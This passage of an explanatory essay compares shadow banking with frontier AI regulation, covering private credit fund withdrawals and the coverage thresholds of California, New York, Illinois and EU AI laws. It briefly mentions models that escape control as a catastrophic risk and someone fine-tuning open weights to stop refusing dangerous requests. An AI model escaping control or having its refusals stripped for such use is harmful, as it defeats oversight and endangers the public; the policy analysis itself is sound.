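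The withdrawals of 2026 are better evidence. Investors mainly withdrew from business development companies (BDCs), funds that lend to smaller companies and are open to ordinary savers as well as institutions. Many let investors ask for their money back every quarter, although borrowers take years to repay the loans. CRE Daily's *Private Credit Redemptions Test CRE Lending Stability* reports that in the first quarter of 2026, withdrawals from these BDCs exceeded new money for the first time. In the second quarter, investors in Blackstone's $79 billion fund asked to cash in 10% of its shares, and the fund allowed 5%.

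A limit like that helps prevent a run. Suppose a fund has 100 shares that it values at $1 each, but its loans are worth only $90 in total. If holders of 50 shares cash out at the stated price, they take $50 and leave $40 for the other 50 shares, or 80 cents each. If the fund lets holders cash out only five shares, $85 is left for the remaining 95, or just over 89 cents each. The early leavers still gain at the others' expense, but not by enough to justify a rush to leave, and the fund doesn't have to sell loans in a hurry.

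Withdrawal limits can also inflate requests, because if a fund shares out the 5% in proportion to what people request, anyone who wants $50 has a reason to ask for $100. The finance professors Itay Goldstein and Yao Zeng see run-like conditions in these funds, citing high withdrawal requests, too little new money, loans that are hard to sell and expensive bank borrowing (Knowledge at Wharton, *Why Semi-Liquid Private Credit Funds Are in Fragile Territory*, 2026).

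In May 2026 the Fed called the risks to stability from further withdrawals "limited and manageable", and worried more that some borrowers would find it harder to get loans, according to Gulf Times' *Fed sees private credit redemptions as ‘manageable’ risks*. Six months later BDCs were still limiting withdrawals, and more money was leaving them than coming in, according to Fan (2026), *美联储重磅报告*, a Chinese news account of the Fed's November report. So far the strain has been gradual, with no collapse like that of 2008. The European Central Bank sounds more worried about investment funds in general. Its *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that rising borrowing and withdrawal pressure could expose the funds' shortage of ready cash.

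### What supervisors could not see

Officials made these judgements with poor information. The Financial Stability Board's *Global Monitoring Report on Nonbank Financial Intermediation 2025* (2025) found no standard definition of private credit in the official statistics of the countries it covers. National authorities had to identify the lenders from proxies and market intelligence. The board complained of "severe limitations" in the data, Reggiori Wilkes reported for Reuters. That same month, the Bank of England announced a stress test of private credit and private equity.

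American regulators had similar trouble. When the SEC created its main reporting form for private funds in 2011, the form had no category for private credit. To identify private credit funds, Berg and Lee had to search confidential filings for likely words in funds' names, then check the matches against commercial databases and the annual reports of pension funds. Some large, well-known funds were missing from the databases, apparently because they had no need to advertise there. Many funds also seemed to have borrowed more than they reported.

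Information about the banks' lending was little better. According to FindKnowDo's *FRB To Require Detailed Reporting On Nonbank Lenders*, Fed governor Michelle Bowman complained that banks reported their loans to hedge funds, private equity firms, private credit funds and business development companies under a single code. This made it almost impossible to tell whether a bank had lent too much to one kind of firm. The Fed planned to make the largest banks report these loans in more detail.

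The Fed was still adding private credit to the national financial accounts in October 2026, as *Introducing Private Credit into the Financial Accounts of the United States* (Stefanescu, 2026) describes. That same month, Fed governor Lisa Cook said private credit did not seem to pose additional risks to the financial system for the moment, but that regulators needed to know more about it (Volkova, 2026, *Fed's Cook downplays systemic risks posed by private credit*).

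The data on this market are too poor for anyone to put a reliable figure on u, though that doesn't prove the market is dangerous. Regulators have learned much of what they know from supervised banks' records of whom they lend to, so a firm inside the perimeter can be a useful source of information on firms outside it.

### Who bears the losses

There is a good case that some risk has moved to people better able to bear it. Matvos, Piskorski and Seru (2026), in *Private Credit, Balance Sheets and Financial Stability*, studied about 1,300 private credit funds, which hold roughly 60 to 70% of the American sector's assets. All three also worked on the mortgage study, where they attributed most of the nonbanks' growth to regulation, so they are unlikely to deny that lending migrated.

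Investors' own money typically covers 65 to 80% of a fund's assets, while shareholders' money covers about 10% of a bank's. If loans lose 15% of their value, a bank with $10 of equity behind $100 of loans can no longer repay everyone. A fund with $70 of investors' money and $30 of debt can still repay its lenders in full, though its investors lose about a fifth of what they put in. Those investors can't start a run, because they have generally committed their money for the fund's whole life of 10 to 12 years, and the loans usually fall due sooner.

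For funds built this way, u may well be lower than h was, at least if we count only the danger to the rest of the financial system. In that case, the migration of company loans made finance safer in two ways, by reducing the risk in banks and by moving loans to firms that are less likely to collapse. The Financial Stability Board takes a compatible view, leaving most private credit lenders out of its measure of bank-like activity because they are not generally prone to runs.

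The case is weaker for parts of the market. The study by Matvos and colleagues mostly leaves out BDCs, which make up about a fifth of private credit and are where the withdrawals happened. Other research they cite finds that BDCs also have much more equity than banks, but equity that investors can ask to withdraw every quarter is less stable than equity tied up for a decade. The study also has less information on small, new and secretive funds.

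Berg and Lee found that the typical private credit fund borrows almost nothing, but the 104 most indebted funds in their data had about $100 billion of assets and only $19 billion of investors' money. If those assets lost a fifth of their value, the investors would be wiped out and the lenders would begin to lose money. Most of these funds were small, but three were among the largest in the sector.

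Investors who can't withdraw their money from private credit funds may still have to sell other assets. They had promised the funds about $300 billion that the funds had not yet asked for, and pension funds owed about a third of it. If the funds called for the money in a slump, investors might have to sell shares and bonds to raise it, as some rich American universities found with similar promises in 2008. Insurers could take losses too, since they reportedly keep about 8% of their assets in private credit, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Private Credit Funds Redemption Restrictions*.

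Matvos and colleagues also point to the conduits of 2007 as a warning. Banks took the conduits' assets back onto their own books to protect their reputations, sometimes beyond what their contracts required. If the banks and managers behind today's funds did the same, losses that patient investors now bear would return to firms that can suffer runs.

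## Which AI developers do the rules cover, and whom do they leave out?

The rules cover developers that train models with very large amounts of computing power, and the American rules put the heaviest duties on those that also have large revenues. So the shadow banking warning is broadly right in its first premise, that AI oversight centres on a few firms. Lawmakers set numerical thresholds, and developers work out for themselves whether they have crossed them. No official chooses the firms, the way the Council chose AIG and MetLife in finance.

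Two such laws apply in December 2026, one in California and one in the European Union. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect on 1 January 2027.

### The laws

California's AI law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). The full text is in AGORA's legislation database as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A "large frontier developer" is one whose revenue, together with that of any company that controls it or that it controls, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

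All frontier developers must publish a short report with each new frontier model, giving details such as its release date, languages and intended uses. They must also tell the state's emergency office about serious safety incidents within 15 days, and they may not punish safety staff who report dangers.

Only large frontier developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and send the state a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from models they use internally. A risk is catastrophic if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escapes control.

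The law's fines also apply only to large frontier developers. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of such a company's yearly revenue. A smaller frontier developer that hides an incident breaks the law but does not face these fines.

The revenue test counts income of every kind, so Google and Meta would meet it on advertising sales alone. It also uses the previous calendar year's revenue, so a laboratory that earns $100 million in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027 stays in the lighter tier until January 2028.

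New York and Illinois copied both of California's thresholds. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. It covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and it exempts academic research at the state's universities. Large developers must register with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises New York's banks and insurers.

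Illinois followed in July 2026 and became the first state to require independent audits of AI developers, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, large developers must hire an auditor every year from 2028. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer and must be able to see unredacted versions of what the developer has published.

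The EU's threshold is ten times lower. Its AI Act generally treats a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations as a source of "systemic risk", which the developer must assess and reduce regardless of its revenue. Developers of general-purpose models below the threshold have lighter duties. These parts of the Act took effect in August 2025 (Kwon and Casper, 2026, *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*).

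### The proposals

Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, published its own proposal in June. Its *Advanced AI Framework* would cover developers that train models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would have to test for four kinds of risk: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The rules would apply to Anthropic and its main competitors but spare smaller rivals the cost of complying.

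The main proposals in Congress began with the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft that appeared in June 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that the draft borrows many provisions from the state laws and would bar states from regulating AI model development for three years. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) calls it the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but thinks its limits on state law would make it harmful overall. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that members of both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act, a separate bill drawn from the draft, in July.

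The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, keeps the states' compute threshold but measures revenue and spending over three years. A developer counts as "large" if, in that time, it has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It would then have to publish a safety plan and hire an auditor every year. "Very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, would also have to let a government-licensed organisation judge whether their precautions are good enough. Scott Franklin, one of the sponsors, said the bill focuses on a "handful of companies" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

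House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the full House by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Congress does not appear to have passed a frontier AI law since then.

| Law or proposal | Training compute (operations) | Money test for the fuller duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Over 10<sup>26</sup> | Revenue over $500 million in the previous year | In force |
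| New York, RAISE Act | Over 10<sup>26</sup> | Same as California | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Over 10<sup>26</sup> | Same as California | Mostly takes effect 1 January 2027; safety plans and audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Over 10<sup>25</sup> | None | In force |
| Anthropic's framework | Over 10<sup>25</sup> | AI revenue over $500 million a year, or AI research spending over $1 billion a year | Proposal |
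| FRONTIER Act, "large" tier | Over 10<sup>26</sup> | Revenue over $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion, over three years | Bill in the House |
| FRONTIER Act, "very large" tier | Over 10<sup>26</sup> | Revenue over $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion, over three years | Bill in the House |

American lawmakers have worried more about covering too many developers than too few. The preamble to California's law refers to "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Each year a state department must recommend whether to change the definitions to keep them focused on developers at the frontier. Keeping that focus will probably mean raising the threshold as the leading models grow.

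The FRONTIER Act goes further in this direction. The official in charge could raise its thresholds by regulation but not lower them. Yet the official must also take account of improvements in efficiency, which let developers build equally capable models with less compute. If a dangerous model came to need only 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the official would have to ask Congress for a new law. Anthropic expects this problem and suggests that governments may eventually need a threshold based on what models can do.

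### How many firms is that?

There is no reliable count of the firms these laws cover. Quoted figures, such as the five to ten American firms in Ball and Ramakrishnan's paper or the three to six in the LessWrong essay on continuous supervision, are judgements about who is at the frontier, not counts of who has crossed a legal threshold. Counting those firms would require each developer's training compute, which companies often keep secret, and its revenue, which private companies seldom have to publish.

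Even the compute figure is open to argument. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count the computing power it used to generate artificial training data, or to run an experiment that didn't improve the model. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations on the main training run and 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> on generating data for that run. The developer exceeds California's threshold only if the operations spent on generating data count. A company near the threshold has an obvious reason to leave them out, and a regulator would need auditors inside the company to check.

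California has no register of frontier developers, so officials rely on companies to identify themselves or guess which ones are covered. New York and Illinois will require large developers to file statements from January 2027, and Illinois will publish the names of those that do. The Illinois list should be the first official one in the United States, but it will omit frontier developers with too little revenue to count as large and any company that wrongly decides it is exempt. Illinois will fine companies that fail to file $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is very little for a company spending billions on AI.

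The EU's law probably covers more developers than the state laws, because it has a lower compute threshold and no revenue test. The number of developers above any fixed threshold also tends to rise as computing gets cheaper. Still, each law probably covers tens of developers at most, a tiny fraction of the organisations that build or adapt AI models.

### Who falls outside

A well-funded laboratory with little revenue has lighter duties under the state laws, because money from investors doesn't count as revenue. Suppose a laboratory spends $2 billion a year, trains a model with 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations and earns $5 million a year from a few research contracts. In California it would have only the basic duties. It wouldn't even have to publish the short report until it made the model available to others. Until then, it would still have to report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers,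 but the state would get no regular account of its work.

Anthropic's framework would fully cover this laboratory, since either high revenue or high spending is enough. The FRONTIER Act requires both for a developer to count as "large." The laboratory would have spent $6 billion over three years, six times the minimum for that tier, but its revenue of $15 million would keep it out. Most companies with a real product would exceed the bill's revenue floor, so the gap is much narrower than California's.

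The American laws do not cover developers of smaller models. This gap was the main worry of California's governor, Gavin Newsom, when he vetoed an earlier and stricter bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. The bill would have required developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, at a cost of more than $100 million, to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) wrote that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous, or more so.

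Newsom's message is an early official statement of the worry that AI rules cover the wrong developers, but it contains only part of the shadow banking argument. He thought dangerous work might appear at smaller developers anyway, not that the bill would push it there, which is diffusion rather than migration. He criticised the bill for lacking an empirical basis but gave no example of a dangerous small model. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to a large model even when people used it for something trivial.

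A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold and did not solve the problem he had described. Its preamble says that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". But SB 53 requires much less of developers than SB 1047 would have, mostly that they disclose what they are doing, so Newsom may have thought that narrow coverage mattered less.

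Highly specialised models fall outside the state laws for another reason. The laws cover only "foundation models", which developers train on broad data and design for general use. A model trained only on genetic sequences would probably not qualify, however much compute its developer used. So even if California cut its compute threshold to a tenth of its current level, its law would still not cover the specialised models that Newsom singled out.

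The rules also mostly leave out people who modify open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. Suppose a company trains a model with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations and publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Someone else downloads them and uses another 10<sup>22</sup> operations, 1/20,000 of the original compute, to train the model on virology and stop it from refusing dangerous requests. California and New York define a frontier developer by the compute that person "has used, or intends to use", so on the natural reading the person who modified the model isn't one. Illinois's wording is a little different but seems to have the same effect.

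The original company may still have duties, because the state laws count publishing weights as deployment. A large developer has to describe its risk assessments when it releases a model, and a careful assessment would consider what others might do with the weights. But the company can't supervise what they do after the release, and no one else has a duty to do so.

Foreign developers are a harder case because a law can cover them and still have little effect. New York's RAISE Act applies to any frontier model that operates in the state, wherever its developer is based. But if a Chinese company with no American office ignored the law, the attorney general would struggle to collect a fine or check how much compute the company had used. Banning its online service wouldn't remove copies of the model that people had already downloaded. The EU has more leverage over such companies if they want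 to sell in its market, but not if they only give models away.

Foreign developers can also be close behind the leaders. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a model that used a similar approach the following January.

### What covered firms do internally

The rules can cover a developer while some of its riskiest work is still hard for officials to see. Kwon and Casper find three gaps in how the EU's rules, the California and New York laws and a 2025 federal bill treat models that a company uses only internally. These models may help to write the company's software or design its next model. They often have fewer safeguards than the public versions because their users are employees, and they often have more power to change the company's systems.

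The laws are often vague about whether they cover internal use. Large developers in California and New York must review their risk assessments before using a frontier model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word. A model might go from an experiment by a few researchers to something the whole company depends on without anyone deciding that its use had become extensive. The federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would forbid developers to deploy a model without following the bill's evaluation rules. But it defines deployment as giving people outside the company access, so the ban wouldn't apply to a model used only inside the company.

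Assessments also go out of date quickly. A company might assess a model in January, then spend February training it on internal code and connecting it to more tools. Each change could be too small to require a new assessment, but by March the model could do much more than when it was assessed. California and New York would get a summary every three months, and the EU requires a new assessment when a model's capabilities change materially. In each case the company largely decides which changes are big enough to matter.

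The third gap is in what officials know about models that companies use only internally. When a company sells a model, customers, journalists and outside researchers find out what it can do, but they don't get that chance with an internal model. The federal bill would let officials demand code, training data and the model itself, but they would first have to know which company to ask. The EU requires a detailed report on a model when the developer puts it on the market. For a model that stays inside the company, officials mainly see a general description of the company's safety procedures and reports of any serious incidents.

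These are gaps in the wording of the rules, and Kwon and Casper don't show that any company has exploited them. The EU gap may also be smaller than it looks, because the AI Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use. Kwon and Casper think most internal models in Europe would fall under the Act once the company connected them to other software.

Newer measures would especially help with information. Kwon and Casper complained in January 2026 that no independent party checks the summaries companies send to California and New York. Illinois passed its audit requirement six months later. Anthropic's framework would have developers report twice a year on any internal model that is substantially riskier than the ones they sell, and give outside evaluators access to the developers' most capable models.

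Like the bank conduits, this problem arises inside firms the rules already cover, so extending the AI laws to more small developers would not address it.

### Rules for companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan think lawmakers should stop using compute to decide which developers to regulate and should instead use features of the company, such as how much it spends on AI research. They point out that no research shows models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to be especially likely to cause a catastrophe. Lawmakers chose the figure as a rough way to catch the generation of models after GPT-4, and it soon began to miss capable ones. A few months after o1 appeared, OpenAI released o3-mini, a smaller model that matched it in mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that o3-mini crossed the threshold. Models like these also perform better when they use more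 computing power after training, which a training threshold doesn't count.

Some dangers don't come from any single model. A company might fail to stop a foreign government from stealing an important research secret, hire someone who sabotages its safety systems, or run hundreds of small models together, each well below the threshold. A law that applies to the company can deal with all of these by requiring good security, careful hiring and honest reporting across everything the company does.

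Ball and Ramakrishnan also think an AI system used by hundreds of millions of people is more like a bank's products than a batch of pills, since its safety depends on constant monitoring by the company that runs it. What a manufacturer does after pills leave the factory usually can't make them more dangerous. But a bank's products can become dangerous overnight if the bank starts managing itself badly, so bank supervisors watch the whole bank.

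Officials can track spending more easily than the technical details of training, and a spending threshold should need updating less often. A high threshold also spares start-ups. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a drawback of basing the law directly on dangerous capabilities, as Anthropic suggests governments may one day do. If finding a dangerous ability in its model brings a developer under stricter rules, the developer has a reason not to look for it, and for now the public depends on developers to look.

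The state laws are a compromise between the two approaches. They use compute to define frontier developers and revenue to determine which of them have fuller duties, including some about how the company runs itself. Ball and Ramakrishnan thought a mixture like this could be a sensible intermediate step. It keeps one of the weaknesses they describe, because California requires a company's safety plan to cover only its frontier models, so the plan can leave out a small but capable model.

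They consider two objections to their proposal. One is that a company could split its research among several legal entities, each spending less than the threshold. They reply that courts and regulators have dealt with this trick before. Courts can "pierce the veil" between a company and its owners, or treat several bankrupt companies as one. Labour law has a test for when separate businesses are really a single employer, and banking law has tests for common control. They also argue that evasion would be easy to spot because there are so few companies at the frontier.

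The state laws already add together the revenue of companies under common control. New York and Illinois also define a "person" to include a group acting together, which should stop several companies from each doing part of a training run to stay under the compute limit. California's law has no such definition. None of the three laws adds a laboratory's revenue to that of an investor who supplies most of its money but doesn't control it.

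The banks' experience suggests that Ball and Ramakrishnan are too confident about this. The notes that banks sold after Enron's collapse to keep conduits off their balance sheets were easy to spot, but the arrangement lasted because it met the letter of the accounting rules and regulators thought the risk was small. AI regulators will have fewer companies to watch, which should help, but they will need to be willing to challenge structures that their own rules technically allow.

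The other objection is that rules for the biggest companies will cover too little if dangerous capabilities spread. Ball and Ramakrishnan take this one more seriously, and can imagine a world in which models well behind the frontier help many people make biological weapons. They reply that the leading companies would still need special oversight in that world, because the newest dangers would appear at those companies first. This is a good reason to keep such rules, but it doesn't address the risks from everyone else.

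For developers the rules leave out, Ball and Ramakrishnan write that they "do not have any very good answer". If only a few companies behind the frontier had the dangerous capability, lawmakers could write a second set of rules for them, but Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt the number would stay small for long. Governments could restrict who may own or use powerful models, but that would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international agreement. They most firmly support heavy spending to protect critical infrastructure from people who misuse AI, and the most advanced models would probably help provide that protection.

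## Is risky AI work moving to less visible developers?

Capable AI is spreading to developers outside the rules, but there is little sign that the rules are causing this. The second premise of the shadow banking warning, that other developers can do the same risky work, is true after a delay of several months. The third, that rules push the work to them, is still mostly conjecture. The fourth, that the work is more dangerous when they do it, is partly right, though some of the most serious known accidents of 2026 happened at the best-known laboratories.

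### How to tell migration from diffusion

If a rule drives work away, the movement should begin when the rule takes effect, or when developers learn that it is coming, and it should be strongest among the developers with the most to lose. If the rule has a numerical threshold, some developers should also keep their models just below it. California's threshold is 10<sup>26</sup> training operations, so migration would produce unusually many models trained with about 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and very few with 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup>.

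Diffusion should look much the same with or without a rule. It should start before the laws take effect and continue at a similar pace afterwards, and developers should cross the thresholds without clustering just below them.

AI capabilities were certainly spreading before the laws existed. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024), a Cambridge master's dissertation, cites research finding that the computing power needed to match a landmark 2012 image-recognition program fell 44-fold by 2019. Later research on language models found that the computing power needed for a given ability halves about every 8.4 months, with a plausible range of 5.3 to 13 months.

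At that rate, an ability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations today will take 10<sup>25</sup> in about 28 months, with a plausible range of 18 to 43 months. A developer could then build a model with that ability without exceeding even the EU's lower threshold, even if it wasn't trying to avoid regulation.

### How far behind the open models are

Open-weight models offer the best measure of how AI capabilities spread, because anyone can download and test them without the developer's permission. Researchers compare them with closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service. Using an index that combines many tests, the research group Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models released between January and May 2026 trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. Its October 2025 estimate was three months.

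Two government bodies have tested hacking ability, which matters more to this argument than general ability. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models 70 short tasks and had them attack simulated company networks. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai published in June 2026, did as well on the short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. On the simulated network, it got as far as a closed model almost seven months older.

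The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reached similar results. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) compares the model's hacking ability to that of a closed model from February 2026, and its overall ability to that of one from December 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the group's findings, adds an October 2026 measurement of Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3.

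| Measured by | Ability | Open-weight models tested | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | Leading models, to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General | Leading models, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 6 months |
| AISI | Hacking | Models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
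| CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The lag is short on every measure, but it has not clearly shrunk. It is also a poor guide to how much less capable the open models are. One of CAISI's tests measures how far a model can get in turning a known software flaw into a working attack. GLM-5.2 scored 21%, while Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a closed model that had appeared two months earlier, scored 57%. A few months made a very large difference because closed models had improved so quickly that spring.

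Public tests probably also overstate how well open models perform. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on LessWrong, used 17 tests and found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. One likely reason is that developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. In programming, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 came within six percentage points of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on a well-known public test, but scored 42% to GPT-5.5's 78% on a test that CAISI keeps private. The two tests differ in other ways, so this is only a hint that the developers outside the rules are somewhat further behind than the headline figures suggest.

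The price of a given ability has fallen a lot. AISI compared costs on hacking tasks that two models of similar ability could both solve every time. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, cost 28 cents. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, compared with $15.17 for the closed model it matched. These are the developers' advertised prices, so they reflect business strategy as well as efficiency, but they are still what users pay.

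### Five routes past a compute threshold

Kembery's dissertation is an early attempt to work out how diffusion would affect AI rules. Most rules assume that a dangerous model needs enormous computing power, so only a few companies can build one and officials can find their data centres. Kembery describes five developments that weaken this assumption under the acronym SHADOW, for small, hidden, augmented, decentralised and open-weight. The acronym is unrelated to shadow banking. More than two years later, three of the five have clearly arrived, one is hard to judge and one has hardly mattered.

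Small models reach a dangerous level of ability with too little training compute to trigger a threshold. A comparison of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, with DeepSeek's V3.2, published in December 2025, shows how quickly this can happen. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train GPT-4 and that DeepSeek used a fifth as many to train V3.2. V3.2 scores about 146 on Epoch's index, while the versions of GPT-4 score between 122 and 126. For scale, the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 is about 8 points.

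Small models still depend a good deal on large ones, because developers can train them on a larger model's answers. Kembery calls this a "slipstream effect". A law that slowed the leading laboratories might therefore slow their followers as well, whereas banks that stopped lending left more customers to their competitors.

An augmented model gains new abilities after its main training, from better instructions, a little extra training or software that lets it work through a problem in steps. Kembery cites an estimate that such methods can be worth 5 to 20 times as much training compute, at less than 1% of the cost. A model trained with 10<sup>25</sup> operations could then perform like one trained with 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>26</sup>, and the upper end of that range is above California's threshold. A model can therefore become dangerous long after its release.

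Reasoning models soon confirmed this. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, agreed with Ball and Ramakrishnan that a training threshold misses such gains. Caputo also expected many more companies to reach the frontier, which would make it harder for officials to rely on knowing who the leaders are. DeepSeek's quick release of a rival to OpenAI's o1 supports this prediction, though the closed laboratories have kept their lead.

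Open-weight models have spread roughly as Kembery expected, but different companies are publishing them. In 2024 it seemed possible that Meta would soon publish the leading model. Meta and OpenAI have since kept their most capable models closed, as AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) complains. Chinese companies now publish the strongest open models. By August 2025 people had shared more than 160,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models alone. The article supports openness because users can inspect such models, adapt them and run them without handing private data to a large company. It also argues that there was little evidence at the time that open models had materially raised the risk of catastrophe.

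In Kembery's scheme, a model can escape officials' attention by falling below a threshold, exceeding it without proper reporting, or operating from another country. Leading open-weight models openly fall below the EU's threshold, since most of Epoch's compute estimates for them are around half of it. Unreported models are difficult to count because a developer who hides one successfully leaves no evidence. The nearest thing to an example in the dissertation is a harmless case from 2024, when an anonymous model briefly topped a public ranking before it turned out to be OpenAI's GPT-4o.

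Italy banned DeepSeek's app within 72 hours in early 2025, but Italians could still download the model, according to *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), a commentary from the Brussels think tank CEPS. The episode shows the limits of European law, but it is not a case of AI work moving abroad, because DeepSeek had been a Chinese company from the start.

There is the least evidence for a move to decentralised training, which spreads the work over many small sites so that no single data centre stands out. Kembery conceded that it played no significant role in 2024. One marketplace for spare computing power offered 85 advanced chips, while a mid-sized AI company might own 5,400. Later that year, the start-up Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on machines on three continents. The training took roughly 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, and a run would need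 more than 150 times as many to reach the EU's threshold.

### Looking for migration

Kembery mentions "regulatory flight" only as a possibility. A team that doesn't need a giant data centre can move to another country more easily. If some countries have weaker standards, developers who are more willing to take risks may release their models from there.

Epoch AI estimates that eight prominent open-weight models published between May 2025 and January 2026 each took between 4.0 and 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train, below the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>. This is weak evidence that developers were avoiding the threshold, because they could have used almost twice as much compute and still stayed under it. The two models published before the EU's duties took effect in August 2025 also used about as much compute as the six that followed. Alibaba published a closed model in September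 2025 that Epoch puts at 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, though it calls that figure speculative.

A shortage of chips would explain the pattern at least as well. Seven of the eight models are Chinese, and the United States restricts the sale of advanced chips to China. If those restrictions are the reason, the rule that shaped the models wasn't a safety rule, and the developers weren't moving to escape it. The check is also weak, because the AI Act became law a year before these duties applied, which gave developers time to adjust, and because Epoch's list gives no compute estimate for most of the newer models.

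California's law took effect in January 2026, which allows another rough check. If it had slowed the companies it covers, or sent some of their work elsewhere, open-weight models should have caught up a little. Instead, Epoch's estimate of their lag grew from three months to four. A change that small could easily be noise, and a law that mostly requires disclosure is unlikely to have much effect. It would make no sense for a company that spends billions on AI to leave the frontier to avoid such requirements.

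Developers have kept products out of places whose rules they disliked. In July 2024 Meta announced that it would not release its next image-capable Llama models in the EU, and blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment. Its main complaint was about data protection law, not the AI Act. Meta kept developing the models in the same place, so no risky work moved to a less visible firm.

Rules could even push developers the other way. AI Frontiers argues that exemptions for cheaper models create a "regulatory cliff". Once an open-weight model crosses the threshold, its developer may be liable for what strangers do with it, which is much harder to control than what customers do on the developer's own service. If the article is right, a cautious company will keep its best models closed, where it can monitor them. Goodhart's mechanism would still apply, but the substitute would be easier to supervise,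 as it was when investors moved to government money market funds. The article does not measure this effect, and companies also have commercial reasons to close their models.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of a rule. A company that moved abroad or split up to stay under a threshold would be much better evidence, if its own documents gave the rule as the reason.

A proper study could use the method of the mortgage research, which compared counties by how exposed their banks were. Researchers would need the training compute of every sizeable model, including those below the thresholds, calculated the same way before and after a law. They would also need each developer's revenue, location and main markets. They could then compare developers that the law strongly affected with similar ones that it barely affected.

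With good compute figures, researchers could measure crowding below a threshold fairly easily. Suppose the general trend predicts eight models just below a threshold and eight just above it. If researchers find 14 below and two above, about six developers have probably held back to stay below it. But only a few dozen developers are near any of the thresholds, so a few coincidences could create or hide this pattern. The mortgage researchers had far more data because they could compare counties across the whole country.

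New York's and Illinois's laws won't help researchers much, because they use California's thresholds and mostly cover companies that California already covers. The revenue threshold may be more useful, because researchers could compare a developer that has just passed it with a rival just below it. They would still have to find out what the rival was doing, and the laws collect the least information from companies below the threshold.

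### Users who move

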